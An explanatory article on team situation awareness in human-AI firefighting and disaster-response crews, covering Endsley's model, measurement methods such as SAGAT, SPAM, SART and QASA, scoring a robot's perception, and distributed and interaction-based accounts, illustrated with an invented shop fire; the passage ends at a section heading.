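# Situation awareness in human-AI teams in firefighting and disaster response

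## What is team situation awareness, and what changes when a machine joins the crew?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's up-to-date knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means for their job and what will probably happen next. The idea comes from military aviation, and researchers now apply it to control rooms, hospitals and emergency crews. Team situation awareness extends it to a group whose members each need to know different things. In firefighting and disaster response, the members often cannot see one another and the scene changes by the minute. Robots, drones and AI software have begun to supply some of the crew's information. A human-AI team consists of people and at least one such machine that pursue a common goal and depend on each other's work.

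### One fire, three levels

In an invented example, a fire is burning in the ground-floor storeroom of a two-storey shop. Two firefighters are upstairs in a smoke-filled corridor, looking for a tenant who may still be inside. The incident commander, who directs all crews and decides who enters and who withdraws, stands across the street. A safety officer walks round the building, watching for dangers to the crews. The storeroom is too hot for people, so another firefighter has driven a tracked robot into it by remote control and is watching its thermal images on a screen near the door.

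Two minutes in, a white patch on the screen marks heat on the storeroom ceiling, and it has widened in the last minute. Noticing the patch is level 1 of situation awareness, perception. Understanding that the storeroom ceiling is also the corridor floor, with two people on it, is level 2, comprehension. Expecting the joists to fail before the search is over is level 3, projection.

The three levels come from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who published the definition in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies expert committee written mainly with military teams in view, uses her definition as its starting point. Level 1 is "perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". The phrase "within a volume of time and space" limits what each person has to know. The crew upstairs has to know about a corridor and the next five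 minutes, while the commander has to know about the whole building, the street and perhaps the next hour.

Each level can fail even when the one below it succeeds. The operator might miss the patch because he is steering round a fallen shelf. He might see it but take it for hot smoke under a sound ceiling. Or he might read the ceiling correctly but misjudge the time left. In *From 911 to Hospital*, an interview study with 25 US emergency medical clinicians, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) regard failures of comprehension as particularly dangerous in dispersed teams. Two people can notice the same cue, draw different conclusions from it, and find out only when their actions no longer fit together.

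Suppose the operator gets all three levels right. He tells the commander, who understands at once. The safety officer has seen the smoke change on the far side and agrees. The commander orders the crew out by radio, but somebody else is transmitting on the channel and the order never arrives.

Three of the five people at the shop have an accurate picture, but the team has still failed. Endsley's 1995 definition explains why, because it treats team situation awareness as the extent to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. The committee also concludes that information held by some members is not enough if the member who needs it does not know it. Individual scores can come from tests such as SAGAT, which freezes an exercise and quizzes the participants, but they are hard to combine into a team score because an average over these five people would look respectable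 despite the failure.

Shared situation awareness is narrower. Endsley and Jones defined it in 2001 as "the degree to which team members possess the same SA on shared SA requirements", meaning the items that more than one member needs. At the shop, these are only where the crew is, what state the floor is in, and whether the order to leave has gone out. The commander also needs to know where the next engine will park, but the crew upstairs does not. A team can therefore have excellent team awareness even if its members share fairly little of it.

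More overlap is not always better. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that a team whose members shared all their information would waste its communication capacity and defeat the purpose of having several members. According to *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026), how much members must share depends partly on how interdependent their tasks are.

Experienced crews need few words because they have shared mental models, which are stable knowledge of how equipment, procedures and colleagues normally behave, built up in training and earlier fires. Situation awareness is the changing knowledge of the current situation that people interpret using these models. A crew without shared models has to talk to reach a common view, and Hou and colleagues note that time pressure or a crowded channel may make this impossible. Some researchers locate awareness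 in the interaction itself instead of in anyone's head.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley, cited by the National Academies committee, found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, including several from military operations and aviation. That number counts only positive results, so it doesn't show how often studies find this link. It also doesn't show how often firefighters die because they lost situation awareness, which is a question for accident investigations.

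### Command, and why a correct picture goes stale

Emergency services organise all this through a chain of command. In the United States, the common form is the Incident Command System. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Incident Command System (ICS)* describes it as a standardised approach that gives personnel from several organisations one hierarchy to work in. It applies to both small and large incidents. Everyone at the shop reports directly to the commander, whereas the hierarchy at a collapsed apartment block has several steps.

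The number of steps depends partly on how many people one supervisor can handle. *14 Management Characteristics of NIMS*, a training firm's guide to the US National Incident Management System, puts the optimum at five subordinates, though it allows very different ratios outside the operations section. By that rule, if a commander already has five subordinates, adding a robot operator and a drone pilot requires another supervisor, who then also has to receive each fact, understand it and pass it on.

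OSHA (2012), the US federal workplace safety agency, explained in a letter that at least two firefighters must enter a dangerous atmosphere together and stay in visual or voice contact at all times, while at least two more wait outside. One of the outside pair may also serve as incident commander or safety officer if they can still carry out a rescue without putting any other firefighter at risk. So at a small fire, the person responsible for the overall picture may also be half of the rescue team.

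In a fire, a crew's awareness can quickly become out of date without anyone making a mistake. A floor that was sound at minute two may be unsound at minute six. Smoke hides the change from the people closest to it, and noise from pumps, alarms and breathing apparatus drowns out shouted warnings. Search work adds unfamiliar layouts and tight spaces, according to *When robots reshape teams*, a paper on search and rescue.

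Radio is supposed to close the gap, but it is unreliable. Hou and colleagues list congested channels, transmissions that people miss when they are busy, and attention that narrows under stress. They also cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and recalled less of the case. Team awareness depends on that communication. The study tested paramedics, not firefighters, but there is little reason to think that smoke and heat make the problem smaller.

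### What a machine adds

So far the robot has been a camera on tracks. Suppose it now picks its own route through the storeroom, and its software marks hot spots and possible victims. The people then have more to keep track of. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, Endsley (2023) divides the awareness a human-AI team needs into taskwork SA, agent SA and teamwork SA.

At the shop, taskwork SA covers the fire, the tenant and the floor. Agent SA is awareness of the machine, including whether the robot is moving under its own control or waiting for a command, whether soot has covered its lens, which corners it has scanned, and where it will go next. Teamwork SA covers who is searching which room, who can take over the robot, and who will call the crew if the ceiling gets worse. An operator can have good SA of one kind and poor SA of another. For example, an operator who is an expert on fire may be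 looking at an image that froze forty seconds ago, and conclude from it that the white patch has stopped growing.

Team members also need to communicate about more than the task. ARLIS (2022), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes a disaster-relief team of a driver, a navigator who takes notes, a medical first responder, an AI-equipped drone that looks for victims with thermal sensors, and an AI-equipped ground vehicle that detects abnormal movement with cameras and vibration sensors. Some of their messages concern the mission. Others keep the team working together, such as those that settle a quarrel or check how somebody is coping.

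The machine needs information about the people as well. The National Academies committee describes three models that both humans and AI systems will have to keep current if they are to share awareness:

- A model of the task environment holds the goals, the plan, the progress so far and who is responsible for what. Equipment with fixed roles hardly needed to update this. A robot whose duties change hands during the fire does.
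- A model of the teammates would tell the robot, for instance, that two people are above the storeroom and that its operator is overloaded.
- A model of itself would let the robot attach a low confidence to a reading from a dirty sensor, or alert a person to take over. The committee calls this "AI self-awareness" and adds that it means only tracking of performance and capabilities, with no implication of consciousness.

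Much of this was still a subject for research when the committee wrote. It left open whether an AI system's awareness of its human operator improves performance at all. It also observed that machine learning systems of the time generally did simple parts of tasks, such as sorting images into categories, and would need causal models to project how a situation would develop. A robot of that kind has something like level 1 awareness and little else: it can mark the hot ceiling, but a person has to work out that the floor will fail. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* argues that newer systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, strain the theory of team awareness itself, because its premises come from all-human teams and more predictable machines.

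A capable machine and a capable firefighter will often hold different pictures of the same situation. The committee gives two main reasons. First, people and AI systems gather information through very different sensors and sources. A robot's camera may register severe heat on the underside of a floor while the crew above feels a barely warm carpet, and both readings are accurate. Second, they will probably interpret information through quite different mental models. Software trained to find people may mark a warm upright shape as a victim, while an operator who knows the building recognises a water heater. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* places the difficulty in the step from raw sensor signals to an understanding of the scene, the level at which many decisions are made.

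Crews send in a robot because its camera can go where people cannot, so a difference between what the robot and the crew see is not a defect in itself. It becomes dangerous when nobody has noticed it.

### Tool or team member?

Most firefighting robots today resemble the first version of the robot at the shop. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes machines that firefighters mostly drive from a distance. They carry thermal and ordinary cameras, laser ranging, temperature and explosion sensors, a hose and a protective water shield. Crews use the data to find the source of the fire, choose between extinguishing and evacuating, and decide whether to send people in. Rescue roboticists strongly prefer robots that do more on their own, to reduce the operator's workload.

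A machine can be that important and still be a tool. The National Academies committee observes that an infantry soldier relies heavily on a helmet and a map, but neither is a team member. The committee considers an AI system a team member only if it is capable of interdependence and has some autonomy in its work. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and it depends on whom the system is independent of and what it can do independently. A robot that backs out of a room by itself when its casing overheats is highly autonomous in that one respect, even if a person steers it the rest of the time.

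Lyons and colleagues require more of a machine teammate: agency (the capability and authority to act), communication, a way of conveying intent, mental models shared with the human partner, and interdependence. To illustrate the difference between a tool and a teammate, they describe a pilot who treats the autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. Their list draws largely on research into human teams and on what leads people to see a machine as a teammate, so it is a reasonable guide to whether people will accept a machine in that role, but weaker evidence about what keeps a crew informed.

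The important change for awareness comes when the crew and the robot depend on each other. While the robot is a remote camera, its operator is the main person who needs to know what it is doing. If the crew retreats behind the robot's water shield, they need to know too, and they have the least attention to spare. *When robots reshape teams* reports that many studies look at one person working with one robot, but few look at how a robot fits into a team of several people in a changing environment.

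Researchers disagree over whether to use the word "teammate". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argued in 2021 that the label overstates what designers can deliver and may deceive users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "tele-bots", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. The National Academies committee concedes that current AI systems fall well short of an effective teammate, but it keeps the word as a standard to build towards and denies that it implies equal authority or ability. The committee answers the objection that a teammate must be human by pointing out that the military has long worked with birds and other animals.

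Search dogs are the favourite example in this argument, and they also appear in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a human factors society's forum. After the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, people worked with trained dogs and with drones whose data had to be processed manually after each flight. The committee concludes from an analysis of that response that nobody should expect a dog or a drone to search the way a human does. This is a good answer to the claim that only humans can be members of a team, but it does not show that a particular drone qualifies. A dog that alerts its handler on the spot comes closer to meeting Lyons's requirements than a drone whose images somebody has to process later.

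*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 experiments and other empirical studies, repeats the stronger claim that people should stop viewing AI as a tool and treat it as a "genuine teammate". The claim appears in the introduction and comes from earlier literature, not from the review's results.

Shneiderman's worry applies at the shop because people expect a teammate to speak up. If the commander thinks of the robot as a teammate, he may assume it will report a failing ceiling, but it only sends pictures to a screen. If nobody is looking at the screen, the two people upstairs get no warning.

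## How is each member's awareness measured and combined into a team score?

Instructors can restage the shop fire in a training building to find out whether a crew would have noticed the failing ceiling. They light the fire themselves, so they know how hot the storeroom is and where the "tenant" is lying, and they can stop the exercise at any time. Most attempts to measure situation awareness rely on simulations like this. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, counts 38 measurement tools. The earlier reviews mention a setting for 25 of them. Of these, 21 had been used in simulations and 12 in real-life work, with some used in both.

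### Stopping the task: SAGAT

The best-known tool is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). It starts long before the exercise with a goal-directed task analysis, in which a researcher interviews experienced people in one role and lists their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. The list for a commander will be quite different from the list for a robot operator. One of the operator's goals is to protect the crew upstairs from the fire below. To decide whether to warn the commander, he needs to know the temperature of the storeroom ceiling (level 1), that the ceiling supports the corridor floor (level 2), and an estimate of how long it will hold (level 3).

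The researcher then turns the needs into questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* repeats Endsley's requirements that a question be clear, concern only what matters to that person's awareness, not ask for an opinion, and have an answer that is easy to mark right or wrong. For example, "Has the hot patch on the ceiling grown in the last minute?" meets these requirements, but "Is the ceiling dangerous?" does not. The invented questions below are for the firefighter who operates the robot, with one column for each of Endsley's three kinds of awareness in a human-AI team.

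| Level | Fire and building | Robot | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Where is the hottest point in the storeroom? | Is the robot moving or standing still? | Which room is the search crew in? |
| 2. Comprehension | Is the hot patch underneath an occupied room? | Is the picture on the screen live? | Does the commander know about the hot patch? |
| 3. Projection | Which room will the fire reach next? | Where will the robot go if nobody intervenes? | Who takes over the robot if you have to leave it? |

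The instructor halts the exercise at an unpredictable moment, because people who expect questions prepare for them. Everyone stops, the radio goes quiet, and someone covers the operator's screen and the commander's board. Each person answers from what they knew just before the halt, and then the exercise resumes. Some researchers choose the times in advance instead. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, froze a mock search with a robot dog at three preset points, when a planned hazard had just appeared. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military staff exercise in which the questions popped up on everyone's monitor at two set times a day.

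Finally, the researcher scores the answers against ground truth, which is what was actually happening at that moment. In a training building, this comes from thermometers, cameras and the instructor's script. An operator asked where the crew is gets a point only for naming the right room, however confident he sounds. The researcher should report the three levels of awareness separately, because an operator who sees the hot spots but doesn't understand them needs different help from one who doesn't see them.

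The marking is objective, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that selecting the questions takes expert judgement and that the published instructions for the task analysis remain largely conceptual. If the analyst leaves out a question about whether the picture is live, an operator looking at a frozen image can still get full marks.

### Asking during the work, or afterwards

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. The researcher asks one question at a time, which the person may postpone until a better moment, and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. The rationale is that people don't need to remember every fact if they know where to find it. A commander who glances at the board and answers in two seconds probably understands the situation better than one who searches for twenty. An instructor can make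 the question part of the exercise by playing the control room and asking over the radio how many people are inside.

The same features make SPAM scores harder to interpret. Because the information stays in view, a question may test how quickly people search rather than what they already understood. People can also postpone answering until they are less busy, so SPAM tends to sample calm moments, when awareness is least likely to slip.

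Self-ratings are far simpler. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate after the task how much attention it demanded (D), how much attention they had available (S) and how well they understood the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S). SART costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt the task, so a fire service could use it after a real fire.

People can't lower their self-ratings for what they never noticed, so the operator with the frozen picture would give himself a good score. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and question-based measures, while self-ratings did correlate with workload and confidence. People who succeed also tend to rate their awareness higher, even when it was poor.

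### Separating knowledge from a habit of saying yes

Two firefighters can have the same information, yet one may believe nearly every radio report while the other doubts most of them. The Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA) measures this tendency to believe or doubt information separately from knowledge. The method goes back to *QUASA* (Edgar, Smith and colleagues, 2000), and *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) sets out the model behind it.

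Participants read statements about the incident, some true and some false, and accept or reject each one. They also say how confident they are. Accepting a true statement is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. Let H be the share of true statements a person accepts and F the share of false statements. Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises, turns these into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

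d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell true from false, and higher values mean better discrimination. A second formula gives the bias:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a person tends to accept statements (a liberal bias), and a positive c means they tend to reject them (a conservative bias).

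Suppose two firefighters each judge ten true and ten false statements. Firefighter A accepts nine of the true ones and five of the false ones. Firefighter B accepts five of the true ones and one of the false ones. Both judge 14 of 20 correctly, and both have the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.28). But A's bias is −0.64, toward accepting statements, and B's is +0.64, toward rejecting them. Both would get the same percentage score, although A is more likely to act on a false report and B is more likely to ignore a true warning.

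The formula cannot be used when somebody accepts all or none of the statements, because z is then infinite. Researchers apply a standard correction, as *Coexisting with sharks* did when it scored lifeguards watching for dummy sharks. A common version adds 0.5 to the number of statements accepted and 1 to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

Researchers have tried this method on fire crews. In *Fire alarm or false alarm*, Catherwood, Edgar and colleagues (2012) reported what they called the first evidence of decision bias among firefighters in two exercises. They associated a conservative bias with misses and a liberal bias with false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the statement. Wrongly accepting "the roof is on fire" wastes some time, while wrongly accepting "the corridor floor is sound" could kill two people.

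Catherwood (2022), in *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, went on to ask whether bias is a personal habit. Fire officers took command in two high-pressure training incidents, and their bias in one correlated with their bias in the other (r = 0.335, p = 0.046). This suggests some consistency, but the correlation is modest and barely significant, so a service can't predict much about an officer's bias in one exercise from their bias in another. Actual and perceived awareness were both high but did not correlate significantly in either exercise, which worries me more for practice than for statistics.

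 A fire officer's certainty therefore said little about whether the officer was right.

*Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity* gave QASA to 22 firefighters after a virtual-reality fire. They judged 68% of the statements correctly on average, with a false alarm rate of 32.5%, and individual scores ranged from 43% to 93%. One participant scored below zero on a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing. The published rates are nearly all multiples of one seventh, which suggests the test had seven true and seven false statements. With so few statements, a single answer can change a person's hit rate by 14 points, so the test is more informative about the group than about any one firefighter.

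### How good are the tests?

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared how often SAGAT and SPAM detected differences in awareness that theory predicted, such as between a good display and a poor one. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64%. SAGAT's rate was 94% among the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes during the task, separate analysis of levels or questions, and enough participants. Excluding small studies was bound to raise the rate somewhat, because they are the most likely to miss a real difference.

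None of the 11 SAGAT studies she reviewed found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload, but six of the 15 SPAM studies did. A plausible reason is that SPAM questions compete with the work, even though they don't stop it, while SAGAT pauses the task. However, one construction study found SPAM less intrusive.

The third criterion was whether scores predicted performance, and here her figures are unreliable. She reported average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that she had averaged only the significant and nearly significant results in each paper. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 222 of the correlations were below 0.46.

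Her other index of prediction gave a paper full marks if it contained at least one significant positive correlation. The median paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test with 24 participants has a 41% chance of being significant. Three independent tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%, of producing at least one significant result. So most papers would get full marks even though most individual tests would not be significant.

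In a larger meta-analysis, Bakdash et al. (2021) collected 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, so awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. Better awareness therefore tends to accompany better performance, but a display that raises a crew's SAGAT score may not help them rescue people. In sport, one review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much there, and firefighting is also physical work.

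*Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as best practice, which seems right given the alternatives. It also notes that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although these summarise more than 200 studies by many researchers. There is little evidence on its reliability. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of how consistently the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72; researchers usually want at least 0.7.

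### The case against freezing

The oldest complaint about SAGAT is that its questions may change the awareness they are meant to measure. If the first freeze includes a question about the robot's camera, the operator will probably watch the camera more closely from then on. The finding that freezes don't harm performance only partly addresses this complaint, because awareness could change without affecting performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* treats the issue as unresolved.

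Another complaint is that SAGAT tests memory. Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply reward people with good memories. But covering a commander's board during the test still penalises the good habit of writing down crew positions instead of memorising them. The complaint applies less to the two firefighters in the smoke, who have little to consult and must work from memory.

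Nobody can freeze a real fire to question the crew, and Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, give this as a reason to look at brain signals instead. Crews could in principle be questioned in real time, but this would take up a radio channel that they already struggle to get through on. Real incidents also lack ground truth at the time. For example, the state of the joists may become clear only when investigators take the floor apart. Salmon's earlier review, *Situation awareness measurement*, argued that no valid and reliable technique yet existed for military command systems, which share many of these difficulties.

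### Scoring the machine's own picture

An experimenter can measure a robot's awareness by copying its software's record of the scene at the same moment the people stop to answer questions, then comparing that record with ground truth. Four such comparisons cover most of what a crew would care about.

- **Map error** is the distance between where the robot's map places something and where it really is. If three doorways are off by 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 metres, the mean error is 0.63 metres. The root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root, is 0.75 metres because it gives the bad doorway more weight.
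- **Missed victims** need two figures. Suppose four dummies lie in the building and the software marks five warm shapes, three of them dummies. It has found 75% of the victims, but only 60% of its marks are victims.
- **Age of data** is the time since a sensor took the reading. A perfect map of the storeroom from two minutes ago may be worthless.
- **Stated confidence** should match accuracy. If the software attaches 90% confidence to ten detections and six are correct, it is overconfident by 30 points.

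The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the detection was correct and 0 if not. For the ten detections above, it is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. If the software had stated 60% each time, the score would have been 0.24. The same calculation works for people who give confidence ratings, so an experimenter could score the operator and the robot on the same scale.

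Some items have no counterpart in the software. For example, a detector that draws boxes around warm shapes has no entry for "two people are standing on this ceiling". Based on the definition of team awareness, the fair rule is to count a missing item as wrong if the machine's job requires it and to leave it out of the score otherwise.

Engineers routinely test maps and detectors on their own, but hardly anyone scores them alongside the crew. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for measuring the awareness of a whole system, and notes that non-human members are hard to question or observe. In the study by Qu and colleagues, a researcher controlled the robot using a fixed script, and only the participants received scores. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, used SAGAT to test what people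 knew about a simulated rescue robot, but did not score the robot's own awareness. The National Academies committee listed as a research gap whether a machine's tracking of its own limits improves coordination.

### From separate scores to a team score

In the training building, the instructor has frozen the exercise and scored three members' awareness. The commander got 9 of his 10 required items right (90%), the robot operator 4 of 8 (50%) and the robot's software 4 of 5 (80%).

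The commander's and operator's lists share five items. Both men know that the crew is above the storeroom, that the fire hasn't reached the shop front, and that nobody has found the tenant. Both wrongly believe that the hot patch has stopped growing, because the video link froze and the operator passed on what he saw. Only the commander is right about whether the crew has finished the corridor, because the operator missed the report.

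| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the members | (90 + 50 + 80) / 3 | 73% |
| Weakest member | Lowest of 90, 50 and 80 | 50% |
| Agreement | Same answer on 4 of 5 shared items | 80% |
| Accurate shared awareness | Both right on 3 of 5 shared items | 60% |

Endsley defines team awareness by whether every member has the awareness their job requires, so the weakest member's score fits the definition best. In a mean, a well-informed commander's score offsets a badly informed operator's, but in a fire the commander's knowledge doesn't make up for what the operator doesn't know. The mean can also rise when a team buys better equipment. Without the robot the mean would be 70%, and adding the robot raises it by three points although neither man knows anything more.

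Even the weakest-member score weights all items equally. The commander's single mistake is about the growing hot patch, the one fact that should make him pull the crew out. Instructors should mark such critical items beforehand and report them separately, whatever the percentages.

The 60% of questions that both men answered correctly is a better measure of shared awareness than the 80% on which they agreed. The definition by Endsley and Jones could be read as agreement, but agreement includes shared mistakes, and a false belief isn't awareness. The 20-point gap is worth reporting too, because it represents mistakes that neither man has any reason to correct in the other. Agreement also needs a check against chance, since two people who guess at yes-or-no questions will agree half the time.

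All of these numbers are rough because the lists are so short. The operator's 4 out of 8 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so an instructor needs many questions over several freezes before ranking one crew above another.

There is little evidence on whether teams with higher awareness scores perform better. Endsley found that shared awareness calculated from SAGAT answers predicted team performance, but only three of the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined measured both awareness and performance for teams. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found a curved relationship between awareness and performance, so a ten-point gain in score may go with a large change in performance for one team and a small change for another.

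The robot made one error, marking a water heater as a person. Its camera was still working, and its software correctly recorded that the hot patch was growing when both men thought it had stopped. The scores in the table don't show why this information never reached the commander. To find out, a researcher has to trace messages between team members, as communication-based measures do.

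## Can awareness be measured in how the team interacts?

One group of researchers looks for awareness in the whole system of people and equipment, and another looks for it in how team members coordinate. Both think measurement should not start with individual scores.

### Awareness spread across people and equipment

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues set out the first account in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), using an example from the fire service. A firefighter carries a handheld gas analyser into a building. The device senses a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and shows that the gas could harm anyone who stays. The firefighter reads the display and decides to get out. The incident commander sees him pause in the doorway, concludes that the gas endangers the whole crew, and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

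The people in this example each have a different picture of the situation, and they don't need the same one. The firefighter thinks about his own lungs and the commander about the crew. Stanton and colleagues therefore say that team members need compatible awareness, not shared awareness, and that each picks up what they need from the others. This can happen without words, though they warn that someone who doesn't know the crew's habits may not understand a signal such as the pause.

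They define distributed situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". By this definition the analyser shares in the awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. They also offer a more modest reading, in which the analyser only perceives, the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects. This reading seems better. The analyser warns about prolonged exposure, but the people who chose the threshold did the projection in advance. If the room fills with a gas they didn't consider, the analyser can't work out the danger.

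To measure this kind of awareness, the researcher draws a network of information. The researcher first interviews an experienced person using the Critical Decision Method, in which the person goes back through an incident decision by decision and describes the cues behind each one. The researcher then picks out what people had to know, links these items in short statements such as "ceiling – holds up – floor", and notes which phase of the job uses each item. Stanton and colleagues applied the method to warship control-room simulators, where an observer also plugged into a crew member's console to hear the radio traffic.

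A small part of the network for the shop might look like this:

| Statement | Robot's software | Operator | Commander | Search crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot patch – is spreading across – storeroom ceiling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Storeroom ceiling – holds up – corridor floor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search crew – is standing on – corridor floor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three statements together justify pulling the crew out, but no team member has all three. The gap is between the software and the operator, so the instructor should check the video link and the alarm settings before sending anyone on a course.

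Studies of working teams fit this picture. *Distributed situation awareness in command and control* (2006) found that team members in an electricity distribution case had different but complementary awareness. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008) found that awareness shifted among the people and equipment on a surveillance aircraft with the phase of the air battle. *Is it really better to share* uses case studies to argue that such differences should change how engineers design systems for collaboration. But under Endsley's definition, members should also know different things because their jobs differ, so these cases can't show which account is right.

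The network is also seriously limited as a measure because none of its three steps checks statements against the actual scene. If the operator wrongly says in his interview that the hot patch had stopped growing, his mistake can be added to the network as knowledge. Saner et al. (2009), who measured shared awareness in a military command structure, warned that failing to correct for errors in people's beliefs may make performance look better than it is.

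### Awareness as something the team does

In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues argue that a team's thinking is an activity, not a property or a product, that researchers should study it at the level of the team, and that it can't be separated from its context. The emphasis on activity suits disaster work, where one definition of cognition, quoted in *Cognition in crisis management teams* (2020), is the capacity to recognise an emerging risk to a community "and to act on that information". On this view, a reading that sits unused in the robot's software is not team awareness.

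*Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (Gorman, Cooke and Winner) examines what it means for a large, scattered team to be aware of a critical change. In its CAST procedure (the name refers to a team's coordinated awareness of a situation), the researcher introduces an obstacle, or "roadblock", that no member can handle alone. Without stopping the team's work to ask questions, the researcher records who notices the roadblock, who tells whom, what they do together and whether they overcome it.

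Suppose the instructor adds a drone to the shop exercise. Its software flies it around the building, and the commander watches its video for smoke coming through the roof above the two firefighters. At 12:00 on the exercise clock, the instructor cuts the video link. The commander's tablet keeps showing the last frame, in which the roof has no smoke. In the script, smoke breaks through at 12:30 and the roof collapses at 15:00.

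The drone's software shows an alert on the pilot's controller, but the pilot doesn't know that the commander is relying on the video. The commander knows how much depends on the video but gets no alert. The safety officer could see the roof by walking round the back but has no reason to go. The crew can leave, but they can see only the smoke in the corridor.

| Clock | Event | What the researcher records |
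|---|---|---|
| 12:20 | The pilot reads the alert | Noticed directly |
| 12:50 | The pilot tells the commander that the picture is frozen | Learned from another member |
| 13:05 | The commander sends the safety officer to look at the roof | Coordinated response |
| 13:40 | The safety officer reports smoke through the roof | Lost information recovered |
| 13:55 | The commander orders the crew out, and they acknowledge | Obstacle overcome |

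The crew got out 115 seconds after the link failed and 65 seconds before the collapse. The team sent all four messages that the instructor had listed beforehand as necessary: pilot to commander, commander to safety officer, safety officer to commander, and commander to crew. The record also shows that the pilot waited 30 seconds after reading the alert before he told anyone, a delay the team could practise shortening.

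Another crew might do worse with the same knowledge. The pilot tells the commander about the frozen picture, the commander answers "let me know when it's back", and at 15:00 the two firefighters are still upstairs. If the instructor had stopped the exercise for a SAGAT test, the pilot and the commander would both have answered correctly that the link was down, and only a question about smoke on the roof would have exposed the problem.

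CAST can also make a team seem aware when it wasn't. If a commander calls the crew out at 12:40 because their air is running low, the team escapes the collapse even though nobody knew about the roof. Researchers therefore have to record who noticed what separately from the outcome. A single trial is weak evidence because it yields only one success or failure, and a crew that has seen the frozen picture once will be looking for it next time.

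### Endsley's reply

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that her critics' objections rest on misreadings of her model. In the model, people move back and forth between the three levels of awareness, which some critics had taken as a fixed sequence. A commander who expects the roof to fail, for example, will look for smoke he might otherwise have missed. Endsley also rejects the idea that a display or a computer can have awareness, and treats both as sources from which people build it.

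Her strongest objection to the distributed account is that it seems to count a team as aware whenever the information is somewhere in the system. That would be a bad rule, because in the shop example all three statements in the network were in the system while the crew was still on the floor.

But Stanton and colleagues say the members' awareness has to connect, and they suggest that a system could also contain knowledge of who knows what, so that each member can find out where to go for information. By that standard, the shop's system was defective too. The psychological approach is also oversimplified. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* describes it as treating team awareness as the sum of individual awareness, but under Endsley's definition, one member who lacks something essential is enough to spoil the team's awareness.

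In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) agreed with Endsley about the fallacies and stressed the distinction between awareness and decision or action. CAST deliberately combines the two, so a failed trial can't by itself show whether the commander misunderstood the roof or understood it and chose badly. The commentary *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015) treats the mind as a means of adapting to what a situation demands, so it puts less weight on anyone's mental picture of that situation.

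Part of this dispute is about what the word "awareness" should apply to, which no experiment can settle. But if the same crews took both tests, researchers could check whether a CAST score predicts a crew's performance in its next exercise better than the individual scores do. *State-of-Science*, a review co-written by Stanton and Salmon, takes the practical position that no single approach fits every problem.

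### When the machine passes on what it doesn't understand
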